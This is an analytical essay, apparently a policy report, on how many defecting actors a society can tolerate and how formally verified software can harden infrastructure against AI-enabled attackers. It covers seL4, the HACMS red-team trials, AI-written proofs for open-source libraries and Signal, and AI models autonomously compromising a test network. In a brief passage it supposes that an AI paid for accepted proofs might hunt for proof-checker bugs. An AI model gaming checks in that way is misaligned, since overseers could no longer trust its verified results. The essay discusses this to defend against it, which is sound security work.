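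| Chance that each actor defects | 4 actors | 12 actors | 50 actors | 100 actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 11% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 46% | 92% | 99% |
| 16% | 50% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

These figures are probably too high for the companies, because their errors are not independent. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they will often be right or wrong together. If their judgements were identical, the chance of a defector would stay at *p* however many companies there were. But the risk still generally grows with the number of actors. Among a hundred actors who decide independently, a defector is more likely than not even if each is 99% likely to comply.

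The number of capable actors may also grow quickly. According to a summary of the governance problem by the teaching programme AI Safety Fundamentals, about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Huawei released a language model of comparable size, and roughly six developers had done so within another half-year. The summary describes a dangerous period between when somebody learns to build powerful AI and when somebody learns to build it safely. The more actors catch up during that period, the more chances there are for a mistake.

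Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should defer to the group, for example by holding a vote, even if they privately disagree with the result. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". Similarly, under a verified-only rule, a developer who felt sure that its unverified system was safe would still keep it off the market until it had a proof that others could check.

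The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When a project needs everyone's participation, the member who thinks worst of it can block it. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused. If a verified-only regime were worthless without universal compliance, any government that could build frontier AI could defeat it by refusing to join. It could refuse because it misjudged the danger, or because the others would offer it a great deal to join.

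Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own principle. History includes many people who were right to ignore their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They accept that it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. The reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and the historical record cannot include any disaster that left nobody to record it. The record is therefore weak evidence about irreversible steps. It is better evidence against a verified-only rule with a very low capability threshold, which would mostly block systems whose mistakes people could correct.

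### How many defectors could society tolerate?

The blog post *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* (2025) describes a scenario in which nine laboratories build safe AI and a tenth builds a system with dangerous goals. People conclude from the nine that the problem is solved, which gives the tenth time to gain power. This is a weakest-link scenario, but the post concludes that safe AI is the only defence against the unsafe system. If that defence works some of the time, the outcome depends on how often it works and how many actors defect.

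A simple model makes the trade explicit. Let *N* now be the number of defectors, and let each make *k* serious attempts a year. An attempt might be a criminal's attack or a careless company's release of a system that could escape control. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe despite every defence. If the attempts are independent, the chance that none ends in catastrophe is (1 − *q*)ᴺᵏ, which is very close to e^(−*Nkq*) when *q* is small. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is therefore about 1 − e^(−*Nkq*).

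Suppose people will accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. *Nkq* then has to stay below about 0.01. With two attempts per defector each year, this gives the following illustrative limits:

| Number of defectors | Highest tolerable *q* |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005, or one success in 200 attempts |
| 10 | 0.0005, or one in 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.00005, or one in 20,000 |

Compliance reduces the number of defectors, *N*, and hardening reduces the chance that each attempt succeeds, *q*. Safety depends only on the product of the two, so halving either has the same effect. A coalition that cannot persuade any of the last ten defectors could be as safe as one that persuaded nine of them, if its defences made each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed.

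Anthropic recommends a similar trade for the industry. Once AI can automate research in fields such as weapons development, Anthropic wants developers to protect their models from the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Members would not have to treat each other as threats, so each developer would need less security as more of the strongest attackers joined.

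Hardening can also reduce *k*, because some attackers will not bother with a hard target. Varian includes an attacker in one version of his model, where the result depends on what a unit of effort costs each side relative to what that side stands to gain. Suppose a unit costs both sides 1 and the defender values the system at 100. If the attacker would gain 20 from breaking it, the attacker gives up and the defender spends just enough to deter it. If the attacker would gain 500, it keeps attacking and the defender has to spend as much as it can. A thief is more likely to give up, while a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is more likely to keep attacking.

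AI may instead raise *k*. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a shortage of skilled labour has limited cyberattacks, and attackers who can replace that labour with AI could launch far more. If each of ten defectors made 200 serious attempts a year instead of two, *q* would have to be a hundred times lower, or one in 200,000, to keep the yearly risk at 1%.

The model treats all defectors as equally dangerous, but they are not. Suppose nine hobbyists and a hostile state again make two attempts each a year. Each attempt by a hobbyist has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each attempt by the state has a one in 100 chance. The total risk is about 2% a year. If all nine hobbyists comply, it is still about 2%. If only the state complies, it falls below 0.02%. The share of actors who comply is therefore a poor measure of how close a regime comes to the safety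 of universal compliance, and evidence on how many dangerous actors a regime could bring in has to be weighed by how dangerous each one is.

### Attackers choose the weakest target

The model also treats *q* as a single number, although a society has many possible targets and some are much better protected than others. Suppose there are a hundred power grids, laboratories and other sites where a catastrophe could start. An attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success at 99 of them and a one in 20 chance at the other. The average is about one in 1,700. If ten defectors each make two attempts a year and choose their targets at random, the chance of a catastrophe is 1.2% a year. If they all find and target the weak site, it is 63%. Protecting that site as well as the others would reduce the risk to 0.2%.

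*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains how gaps in a defence affect the return on defensive spending. A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an invader can walk around the shorter one. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, and the German plan exploited the gap. In the paper's models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered flaws, increased spending by both sides helps attackers at first, because it gives them more means to exploit the gaps. Once spending is high enough, defenders cover nearly everything and further growth favours them.

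This suggests that a hardening programme might add little safety for years, then a great deal as it nears completion. It also suggests that money spent on the best-protected sites may be wasted. The forum post *the dual use gap* warns that small organisations, local governments and volunteer software maintainers may not get defensive AI even if it improves faster than offensive AI.

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) describes the attacker's traditional advantage in cyberspace, where defenders have to secure a vast number of possible entry points and attackers need to succeed only once. That is a little too pessimistic for catastrophes, because an attacker could succeed in breaking into a bakery's computers without threatening civilisation. The weakest link that matters is the weakest target whose failure could be catastrophic, and there are far fewer such targets than there are computers.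 Poorly protected targets count only if they provide a way into something more important, or if an attacker could disable enough of them at once to cause a catastrophe.

Hardening thus moves the weakest link from the actors to the targets. This is an improvement in some ways, because a government can list its power stations more easily than everybody who has copied an AI model, and the owner of a power station usually wants to keep it running. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn to a shared good in several games. As theory predicted, players left the work to others least in the weakest-link version and most in the best-shot version. People have a strong reason to contribute when everybody benefits and one shirker can ruin the result. This gives some hope that the owners of vulnerable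 sites will do their part, since they want the defence to succeed, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to defectors who want it to fail.

### Flaws that many defences share

Defenders often use several safeguards together. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the standard calculation, in which two redundant components that each fail at most once in *n* cases fail together at most once in *n*² cases. If the failures are independent, as this calculation requires, two filters that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss only one in 10,000. But if the same developer trained both filters on the same data, they might miss the same attacks, and the second filter would add nothing. Even if they shared only a tenth of their misses, together they would miss about one attack in 1,000, ten times as many as the calculation predicts.

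Operators who reuse one world model all inherit its mistakes, even if their systems are verified. Extra proof checkers would not help, because every checker would correctly confirm a proof that starts from a false assumption in the model.

Shared flaws matter most when a society could survive a few disasters but not many at once. Suppose ten defectors each make two attempts a year, each attempt has a one in 2,000 chance of success, and it would take five successes in the same year to bring civilisation down. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. If they all depend on one flaw, which has a one in 2,000 chance of being exploitable in any given year, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but either all twenty succeed or none do. The chance of collapse is then one in 2,000. Yet the chance of at least one success in a year falls from about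 1% to 0.05%, so a society that tracked only how many years had a successful attack would wrongly believe it had become safer.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that AI could make this worse by concentrating information or control in a few high-risk targets, and that removing manual controls could make systems less resilient under attack. If a regime gave every power grid the same verified controller, the grids would run well until somebody found a case that the world model left out, and then all of them could be vulnerable. Using different designs in different places would limit the damage, but each design would have to be verified separately.

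### Harm without recovery

After most disasters, the survivors find out what went wrong and improve their defences. The tolerance model can then treat each year separately, with a lower *q* after each failure. Some harms would leave nobody able to do this, and for those the risk accumulates over the years. A constant 1% annual risk becomes about 63% over a century. To keep the risk over the century to 1%, a society with ten defectors who each make two attempts a year would need a *q* of about one in 200,000, a hundred times stricter than the limit for a single year.

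Steady improvement would help more than any fixed level of protection. If *q* starts at one in 200 with the same ten defectors and halves every year, the risk is nearly 10% in the first year but only about 18% over all future time, because the later risks shrink so fast. If the number of defectors also doubles each year, the two changes cancel out, the yearly risk stays about the same, and the total passes 60% within ten years. The order of events therefore matters as much as the quality of the defences, especially if attackers obtain a dangerous capability soon after defenders do.

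### When one defector is enough

The claim that everyone is only as safe as the least restricted actor is strictly true at one extreme of the tolerance model, where a single success is enough for catastrophe and defences have little effect, so *q* is close to 1. A limit of 1% a year would then allow about one serious attempt per century worldwide. No coalition that left out a capable and willing attacker could meet that limit, however good its members' certificates were.

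If either condition fails, so does the strict claim. When defences stop most attempts, a society can tolerate some defectors, though the number may be very small. It can tolerate more when a catastrophe takes many separate successes, as long as its defences do not all share a flaw. The strict claim can hold for one kind of attack and fail for another at the same time. An attack that needs a software bug fails if the bug has been removed, whereas a pathogen released into a crowd could do its damage without touching a computer. Bostrom's biological example comes close to meeting both conditions, but he allows that the danger could end. Compliance would have to be universal only until people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently unless people lose the ability to make the weapon.

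## How does a proof protect a system from an attacker who obeys no rules?

Society can tolerate defectors only if its defences hold against attackers more capable than the people who built and tested them. Testing can't show this, because a better attacker may think of inputs the testers did not. A security proof, like the one for the electronic lock, covers whatever input the attacker chooses.

This reasoning depends on a threat model, a written list of what the defenders assume an attacker can and cannot do. The proof covers only attacks that fit those assumptions, so a proof about everything people can type into the lock does not cover someone who removes the door from its hinges.

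### A firewall with a proof

In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as the leading candidate for demonstrating the programme's tools. The firewall would protect point-to-point connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires for such connections, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

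A simplified firewall might sit between the internet and the switches of an electrical substation. It shares a secret key with the grid's control centre. Each genuine packet from the centre contains a command, a serial number that goes up with each packet, and a code, called a tag, computed from the command, the number and the key.

The designers start with the specification. Let *n* be the highest serial number the firewall has accepted so far. For every packet *p* and every *n*, the firewall may pass on a command *c* after receiving *p* only if *c* is on a list of permitted commands and *p* consists of *c*, a number *i* greater than *n*, and the correct tag for *c* and *i*. A firewall that blocked everything would satisfy this, so the designers also require it to pass on the command in every packet that meets these conditions.

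The code checks the packet's length, splits it into its three parts, recomputes the tag, and then checks the number and the command. If any check fails, it discards the packet. Otherwise it sets *n* to *i* and passes on the command.

As with the lock, the program reaches the line that forwards commands only if every check has succeeded. These checks would not be enough if a packet could alter the program while being read. Many real attacks do this by sending more data than the program has made room for, so the excess overwrites other memory. The proof must therefore also show memory safety, meaning that the program never reads or writes outside its allotted space, whatever the packet contains.

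An attacker might also record a genuine packet and send it again later. The proof shows by induction that *n* is always at least as high as every serial number already accepted. This is true at the start, when the firewall has accepted nothing. A rejected packet changes nothing. The firewall accepts a packet only if its number *i* is above *n*, and it then sets *n* to *i*, so the claim stays true. A repeated packet therefore has a number no higher than *n*, and the firewall discards it. The argument works for any number of packets in any order.

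Finally, a trusted checker verifies the proof. Dalrymple expects the checker to be harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, but the grid's operator still has to trust the specification and the equipment.

The threat model assumes attackers can read the source code, watch and delete traffic, and send whatever they like, but cannot learn the key or touch the equipment. They can still flood or cut the connection so that no genuine commands arrive. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) faced the same problem with a drone, since nobody can stop an attacker from jamming a radio link. They specified what the drone should do when it loses contact, and a substation could similarly hold its last safe setting.

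Attackers can also take over the control centre, in which case the firewall would correctly pass on their commands. Cofer and colleagues found no straightforward defence against somebody who steals an authorised user's identity. A gatekeeper like Rafy's, placed behind the firewall, could block some harmful commands, because it checks what a command would do rather than who sent it.

### Proving an operating system's core correct

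The firewall's proof is of little use if another program on the same computer can rewrite the firewall's memory. The kernel is meant to prevent this. It is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4 is a "microkernel", which does only this basic work and is therefore small enough to verify.

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives an abstract specification of how an operating system kernel should respond to every request. It then proves that each step of the kernel's C program matches a step the specification allows, so no sequence of steps can depart from it. The proof allows programs running on the kernel to make any change to memory they have access to, so it covers malicious programs without needing a list of what they might do.

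Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the 200,000-line proof took 20. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that others could reuse. The team expected a similar kernel to need about six person-years of proof work.

By the time the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. The verification found another 144. Many were simple typos, but some could have crashed the kernel or created security vulnerabilities. Code that has had more testing may contain fewer undiscovered defects. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that an effort to verify this widely used code found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities. The proofs still rule out certain errors for all inputs within their scope.

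In 2009 the seL4 team had to assume that the compiler, 600 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware worked correctly. According to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the group has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

### Red teams against two aircraft

The best evidence that verification can protect real machines comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in the 2010s. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that the researchers assumed attackers knew everything about a system, including its source code, but had no physical access to it. They also assumed that the hardware was correct. They focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use these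 against many machines at once.

The programme hired a red team of professional hackers to attack a hobbyist's quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. At the start, the team took over the quadcopter in flight and made it ignore its operator. Cofer and colleagues report that the team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

In the first of three 18-month phases, the researchers gave the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the code was memory-safe, that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it would eventually act on any genuine message that reached it. The red team then had six weeks and the full source code but failed to break in.

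In a harder test during the next phase, the researchers put seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground and divided its software into two partitions. One held the verified, security-critical code, and the other held camera software running on Linux, an unverified operating system. They gave the red team administrator's control of the Linux partition on both aircraft, as if it had already broken in. After six weeks, the team could destroy the camera software but could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) reports that the researchers repeated the test with the helicopter in the air and two test pilots on board, and the red team failed again.

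In the last phase, the attacks came from a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software and from a camera with malicious software preinstalled. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted zone. DARPA later took the quadcopter to the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, where it also withstood attack, according to Gernot's (2021) announcement on the seL4 mailing list.

The contrast between the early and late attacks is impressive, although these accounts come from people who ran the programme or worked on it. The attacks also had the usual limits of tests. They mainly probed the assumptions and the unverified parts, since the proofs already covered the rest, and six weeks of human effort is weak compared with what many AI agents might manage. In its final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". That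 is more accurate than DARPA's later statement that a proof of what software does and doesn't do "implies someone cannot hack it".

### Flaws at the edges

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified programs that keep data consistent across several computers and found 16. None was in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking there. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

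One of the programs assumed a reliable network, but the type of connection it used can lose messages or deliver them twice. The shim layer did not filter out duplicates, so an old update could overwrite a newer one. Two of the bugs in the tools were more worrying because they could make a tool report that an incorrect program had passed verification.

The three programs were research prototypes, but other verified software shows the same pattern. According to Fisher and colleagues, the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers. The few in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. About six years of computing time turned up no errors in CompCert's verified middle section of the kind found in every other compiler. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) later reviewed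 the compiler's known problems and found none in the verified parts.

People now use AI to look for bugs that proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of zlib written in Lean. According to a summary by jmason.ie (2026), Claude did much of the testing, and the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs. But the tests found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, so other verified programs might share it.

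Even the trusted checker can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made Lean appear to accept a very short bogus proof of a theorem whose real proof takes 13 million lines. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since written a patch. The CompCert review calls it unlikely that someone would hit a checker bug by accident without noticing anything wrong. That is less reassuring when an AI writes the proofs, because an AI that gains from having its proofs accepted might search for such a bug. Running several independently written checkers would help, as long as they do not share the bug.

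In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the parts that the proofs relied on without checking (the specification, shim layer and supporting tools) typically came to only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing kit they built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Defenders of a verified system therefore know where to look for bugs, but so do attackers.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If the firewall's designers had forgotten to include serial numbers in the specification, the program would still meet it and the checker would accept the proof. But an attacker could record a genuine command to disconnect a line and send it again on the coldest night of the year. Klein and colleagues concede that a proof cannot guarantee that a specification describes what users expect. Their main safeguard is a specification that is about a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts,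 which makes it easier to review.

Reviewers still miss mistakes. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found significant bugs in the specifications of code that other researchers had already verified. In some cases, the verification could never reach the condition it was supposed to check, so the code would have passed whether or not the condition held.

The hardware can also behave in ways the proof doesn't cover. A fault might flip a digit in memory after the firewall has checked a packet, or change the stored value of *n*. The proof applies only to a machine without such faults. HACMS excluded them from its scope, and Fisher and colleagues also excluded side channels, which leak secrets through something other than a system's intended output, such as its timing.

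The electronic lock could have a side channel even after its programmer has fixed the bug. If it compares digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, it takes slightly longer to reject a code that starts correctly. An attacker who measured the delay precisely could work out the key one digit at a time, in at most 200 attempts instead of up to 10²⁰. The lock would still open only for the correct key, so the original proof would still be valid. The designers could add a requirement that the timing must not depend on the key, but they would have to think of it, and their model would have to describe the processor's timing accurately.

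*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a broader objection from Andrew Dickson, a critic of guaranteed safe AI, based on the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Dickson says the guarantee covered only whether the onboard software would run as designed, not the physical process of landing or even whether a short circuit might stop the computer.

Ammann replies that cautious models and monitoring can make up for this. This answer is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers understand the physics well, but weaker for a landing on ground that nobody has visited. Dickson's objection matters less for the firewall, whose guarantee is about which packets get through, unless the operator treats that guarantee as proof that the power will stay on.

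### Ending the cycle of attack and patch

Software companies usually fix a vulnerability after somebody finds it, and by then attackers may already have used it. Ammann argues that bug-finding AI will not end this cycle, because it helps attackers as much as defenders, but that verified software "could plausibly allow us to exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely".

The claim about bug-finding is a little too strong. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable bugs, and each side's AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. The defenders fix every bug they find before any attack, but they miss about ten, and the attacker is almost certain to find at least one of those. If both sides improve to 99%, the attacker's chance of finding a bug the defenders missed falls to about 63%, and at 99.9% it falls to about 10%. So equal improvements can favour the defenders, if they patch in time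 and new code does not introduce new bugs.

But this depends on the two sides being equally good at finding bugs. If the defenders find 99% of the bugs and an attacker with better AI finds all of them, the attacker's chance is again about 63%, and faster patching doesn't lower it. If a proof shows that the program has no such bugs, even the better AI has none to find. Verification is so important to the view that society can tolerate defectors because it could protect defenders from attackers with more capable AI.

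The evidence from seL4 supports a limited version of Ammann's claim. Klein and colleagues note that programmers no longer need to fix implementation bugs in a verified kernel. They still have to update the proof when they add features, and one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify. DARPA estimates that roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in a standard public list relate to parsing, the step in which a program reads outside input, as the firewall does when it splits up a packet. Verified parsers could therefore remove a large share of known kinds of flaw, although attackers would turn to those that remained.

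Ending the cycle "entirely" would take much more. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues thought that verifying all software to the highest standard would never be possible. They recommended verifying the parts that keep the rest contained, and compared this to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. On the HACMS aircraft, an attacker could still wreck the camera software, but this no longer endangered the flight. A society that hardened its infrastructure in the same way would still suffer successful attacks, but far fewer of them could spread to vital systems. How quickly it could harden that infrastructure depends largely on how far AI can take over the work of writing proofs.

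### What a stronger attacker can change

Some guarantees hold however capable the attacker becomes, while others also depend on limits to what the attacker can discover or do. The firewall's tag depends on such a limit. If the tag is 128 bits long and guessing is the best way to forge it, an attacker who made a billion guesses a second for a century would have about a one in 10²⁰ chance of success. The proof establishes that the firewall rejects every wrong tag, but not that guessing is the best method. For the tags in common use, that is an unproven assumption, and a more capable AI might find a better method.

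| What the defender wants | What a proof can establish | What a stronger attacker can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program passes on only what its specification allows | This, for every input, if the hardware works as modelled | Nothing |
| A compromised program cannot leave its partition | This, on the same condition | Nothing |
| Nobody can forge a tag without the key | That forging is as hard as some mathematical problem | May solve the problem faster than expected |
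| The equipment leaks no secrets | That it has none of the leaks the model describes | May find a leak the model leaves out |
| Genuine commands arrive | That the system responds safely if they do not | Can block more connections for longer |
| Authorised people give only proper commands | That the system refuses commands on a forbidden list | May deceive, bribe or impersonate people more effectively |
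| The physical outcome is safe | That it is safe according to the world model | May find situations where the model is wrong |

Defenders can sometimes prove what they previously had to assume, as the seL4 team did with the compiler. Nobody knows how to do the same for an operator's judgement, so a more persuasive attacker would remain a threat even if every program in the control centre were correct.

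## Can defences be verified before attackers get the same AI?

A proof keeps out a more capable attacker only if someone writes it and installs the proven software before the attack. If every important program took as many years of proof work as seL4, defenders would have little hope of finishing in time. In autumn 2026, two AI companies showed that AI can write very large proofs about existing software in weeks. AI also became much better at breaking into networks that year.

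Whether defenders are ready before attackers get the same AI depends on how long it takes to write the proofs, how long it takes to install the verified software, and the lead time, which is the period between a dangerous capability first appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. If the proofs take one month, installation takes eight, and the lead time is six, attackers have three months to exploit flaws that the verified version has removed, at sites that have not yet installed it.

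### Turning tests into proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Libraries are ready-made code that other programs use for common jobs, such as opening a picture or unpacking a file, so a flaw in a popular one can expose thousands of programs.

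The project started from existing tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that "fuzzes" open-source libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements. Each statement is that the compiled program finishes normally for every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

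A proof can catch bugs that fuzzing misses. Suppose a library unpacks compressed pictures and stores the number of pixels as a 32-bit number, which cannot exceed about 4.29 billion. If a file declares a picture 70,000 pixels wide and 70,000 high, the count should be 4.9 billion. The stored number wraps around to about 605 million, so the program sets aside too little memory and then writes past the end of it. A fuzzer that mostly tries small pictures might run for years without finding this. A proof has to show that every write lands inside the memory set aside, and that step fails for any picture with too many pixels. Once the programmer makes the library reject such pictures, the step succeeds.

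Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked Claude's proofs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that they total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work took a few weeks, but would have taken 18,000 person-years at the seL4 team's pace of roughly 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. That comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because a long proof is not necessarily hard, and "never crashes" is a much weaker property than the full correctness that the seL4 team proved.

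OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anyone who installs the fixes benefits, whether or not they care about proofs.

A library can satisfy these statements and still do its job badly. For example, a picture decoder that turned every image upside down would pass. Claude therefore proved that two other programs behave as specified. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for that format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how the language behaves. That description could have been wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases,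 and the disagreements were known edge cases.

The no-crash proofs are also limited to code that the 239 entry points can reach, running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of Linux and of the processor. OpenNET's list of the risks they leave out includes faulty hardware and dynamic linking, in which a program loads some of its code from separate files.

The choice of processor matters most for anyone who wants to install the verified code. Claude's proofs cover code compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, but most servers and desktop computers use x86 chips. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces different instructions, which the RISC-V proofs do not cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two security companies believe is the first published proof of everything an x86 program of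 a common type does when it runs on Linux. Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V, and the project also relies on expert guidance, so proofs for the computers that most companies own are some way behind.

If "a few weeks" means three, the same effort could cover about a thousand libraries in six months, and more computing power could speed this up. But the remaining libraries may be harder. Anthropic published specifications for some targets that Claude could not prove. An attacker might look at those first, although a failed proof may only mean that the code was complicated.

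### Proving what Signal is for

In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind system that tackles a harder kind of property. Signal is an encrypted messenger, and its users care more about whether anyone else can read their messages than about whether it crashes.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, give the technical account. People guide one AI agent as it writes a specification in Lean. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms it against the approved specification. The agents proved four main properties of Signal's code:

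| Property | What it means for a user |
| --- | --- |
| Handshake secrecy | Someone who listens to two phones agreeing on a key cannot learn the key |
| Authentication | The person at the other end is who they appear to be |
| Forward secrecy | A thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages |
| Post-compromise security | After a thief loses access, later messages become private again |

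The proofs apply to unmodified code compiled for the type of processor in most phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues call them the first to connect guarantees of this kind to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. This took four weeks, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), and DeepMind says such tasks used to take expert teams years.

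The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a mathematical description of the processor. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel in 2009, and a mistake in those lines could make the guarantee weaker than it looks. To check that the specification was strict enough to be useful, the researchers put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that both times, the system proved the altered version was insecure. This is a good test, but two known bugs cannot show how many unknown mistakes the specification would miss.

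EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program is a small test program for one-to-one messaging and includes only part of Signal's library. The guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the phone, so an attacker who controls the phone can still read messages on the screen.

### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

Claude handled 123 libraries in a few weeks, while DeepMind's agents spent four weeks on part of one. The difference comes largely from the specifications. Claude's specification, "it never crashes", means the same thing for every program, and OSS-Fuzz had already supplied the tests. A water-treatment plant can't reuse Signal's specification, so somebody has to work out what the plant's software must never do and write it down precisely.

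In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They cite an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that an exercise run entirely by AI does not yet establish that the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but DeepMind's 26,000 trusted lines suggest that they are right.

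However, keeping a proof up to date, which was slow work for the seL4 team, should get easier. Langley (2026) notes in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, the proof mainly just has to exist, even if it is ugly. People who maintain proofs by hand have to organise them carefully so they can adapt them when the code changes. This matters much less if an AI can write a new proof overnight. A verified library could then keep pace with ordinary software development, as long as the specification stays the same.

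### A hardened network falls

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network has about 20 computers and weak defences, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

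The institute then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder network, Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, this one had no weak path planted for the models to find. In AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help:

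| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. Its chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

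Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

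That is true, but some of the conditions matter more than others here. A defector using a stolen model, or an equally capable downloadable one, would not face OpenAI's safeguards, so switching them off makes the test more relevant to a verified-only regime. The missing security team and the extra access are better reasons for caution. A real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours and lock the affected accounts. All twelve successes also come from one network. They show that the model beats this network reliably (with a true success rate of 78%, a run of twelve would happen only about 5% of the time), but other networks may be harder.

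The test doesn't show that verified software fails either. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, which is quite different from having a proof. Breaking into a company network usually takes many steps, and the no-crash proofs could block only those that rely on a crash or a memory error.

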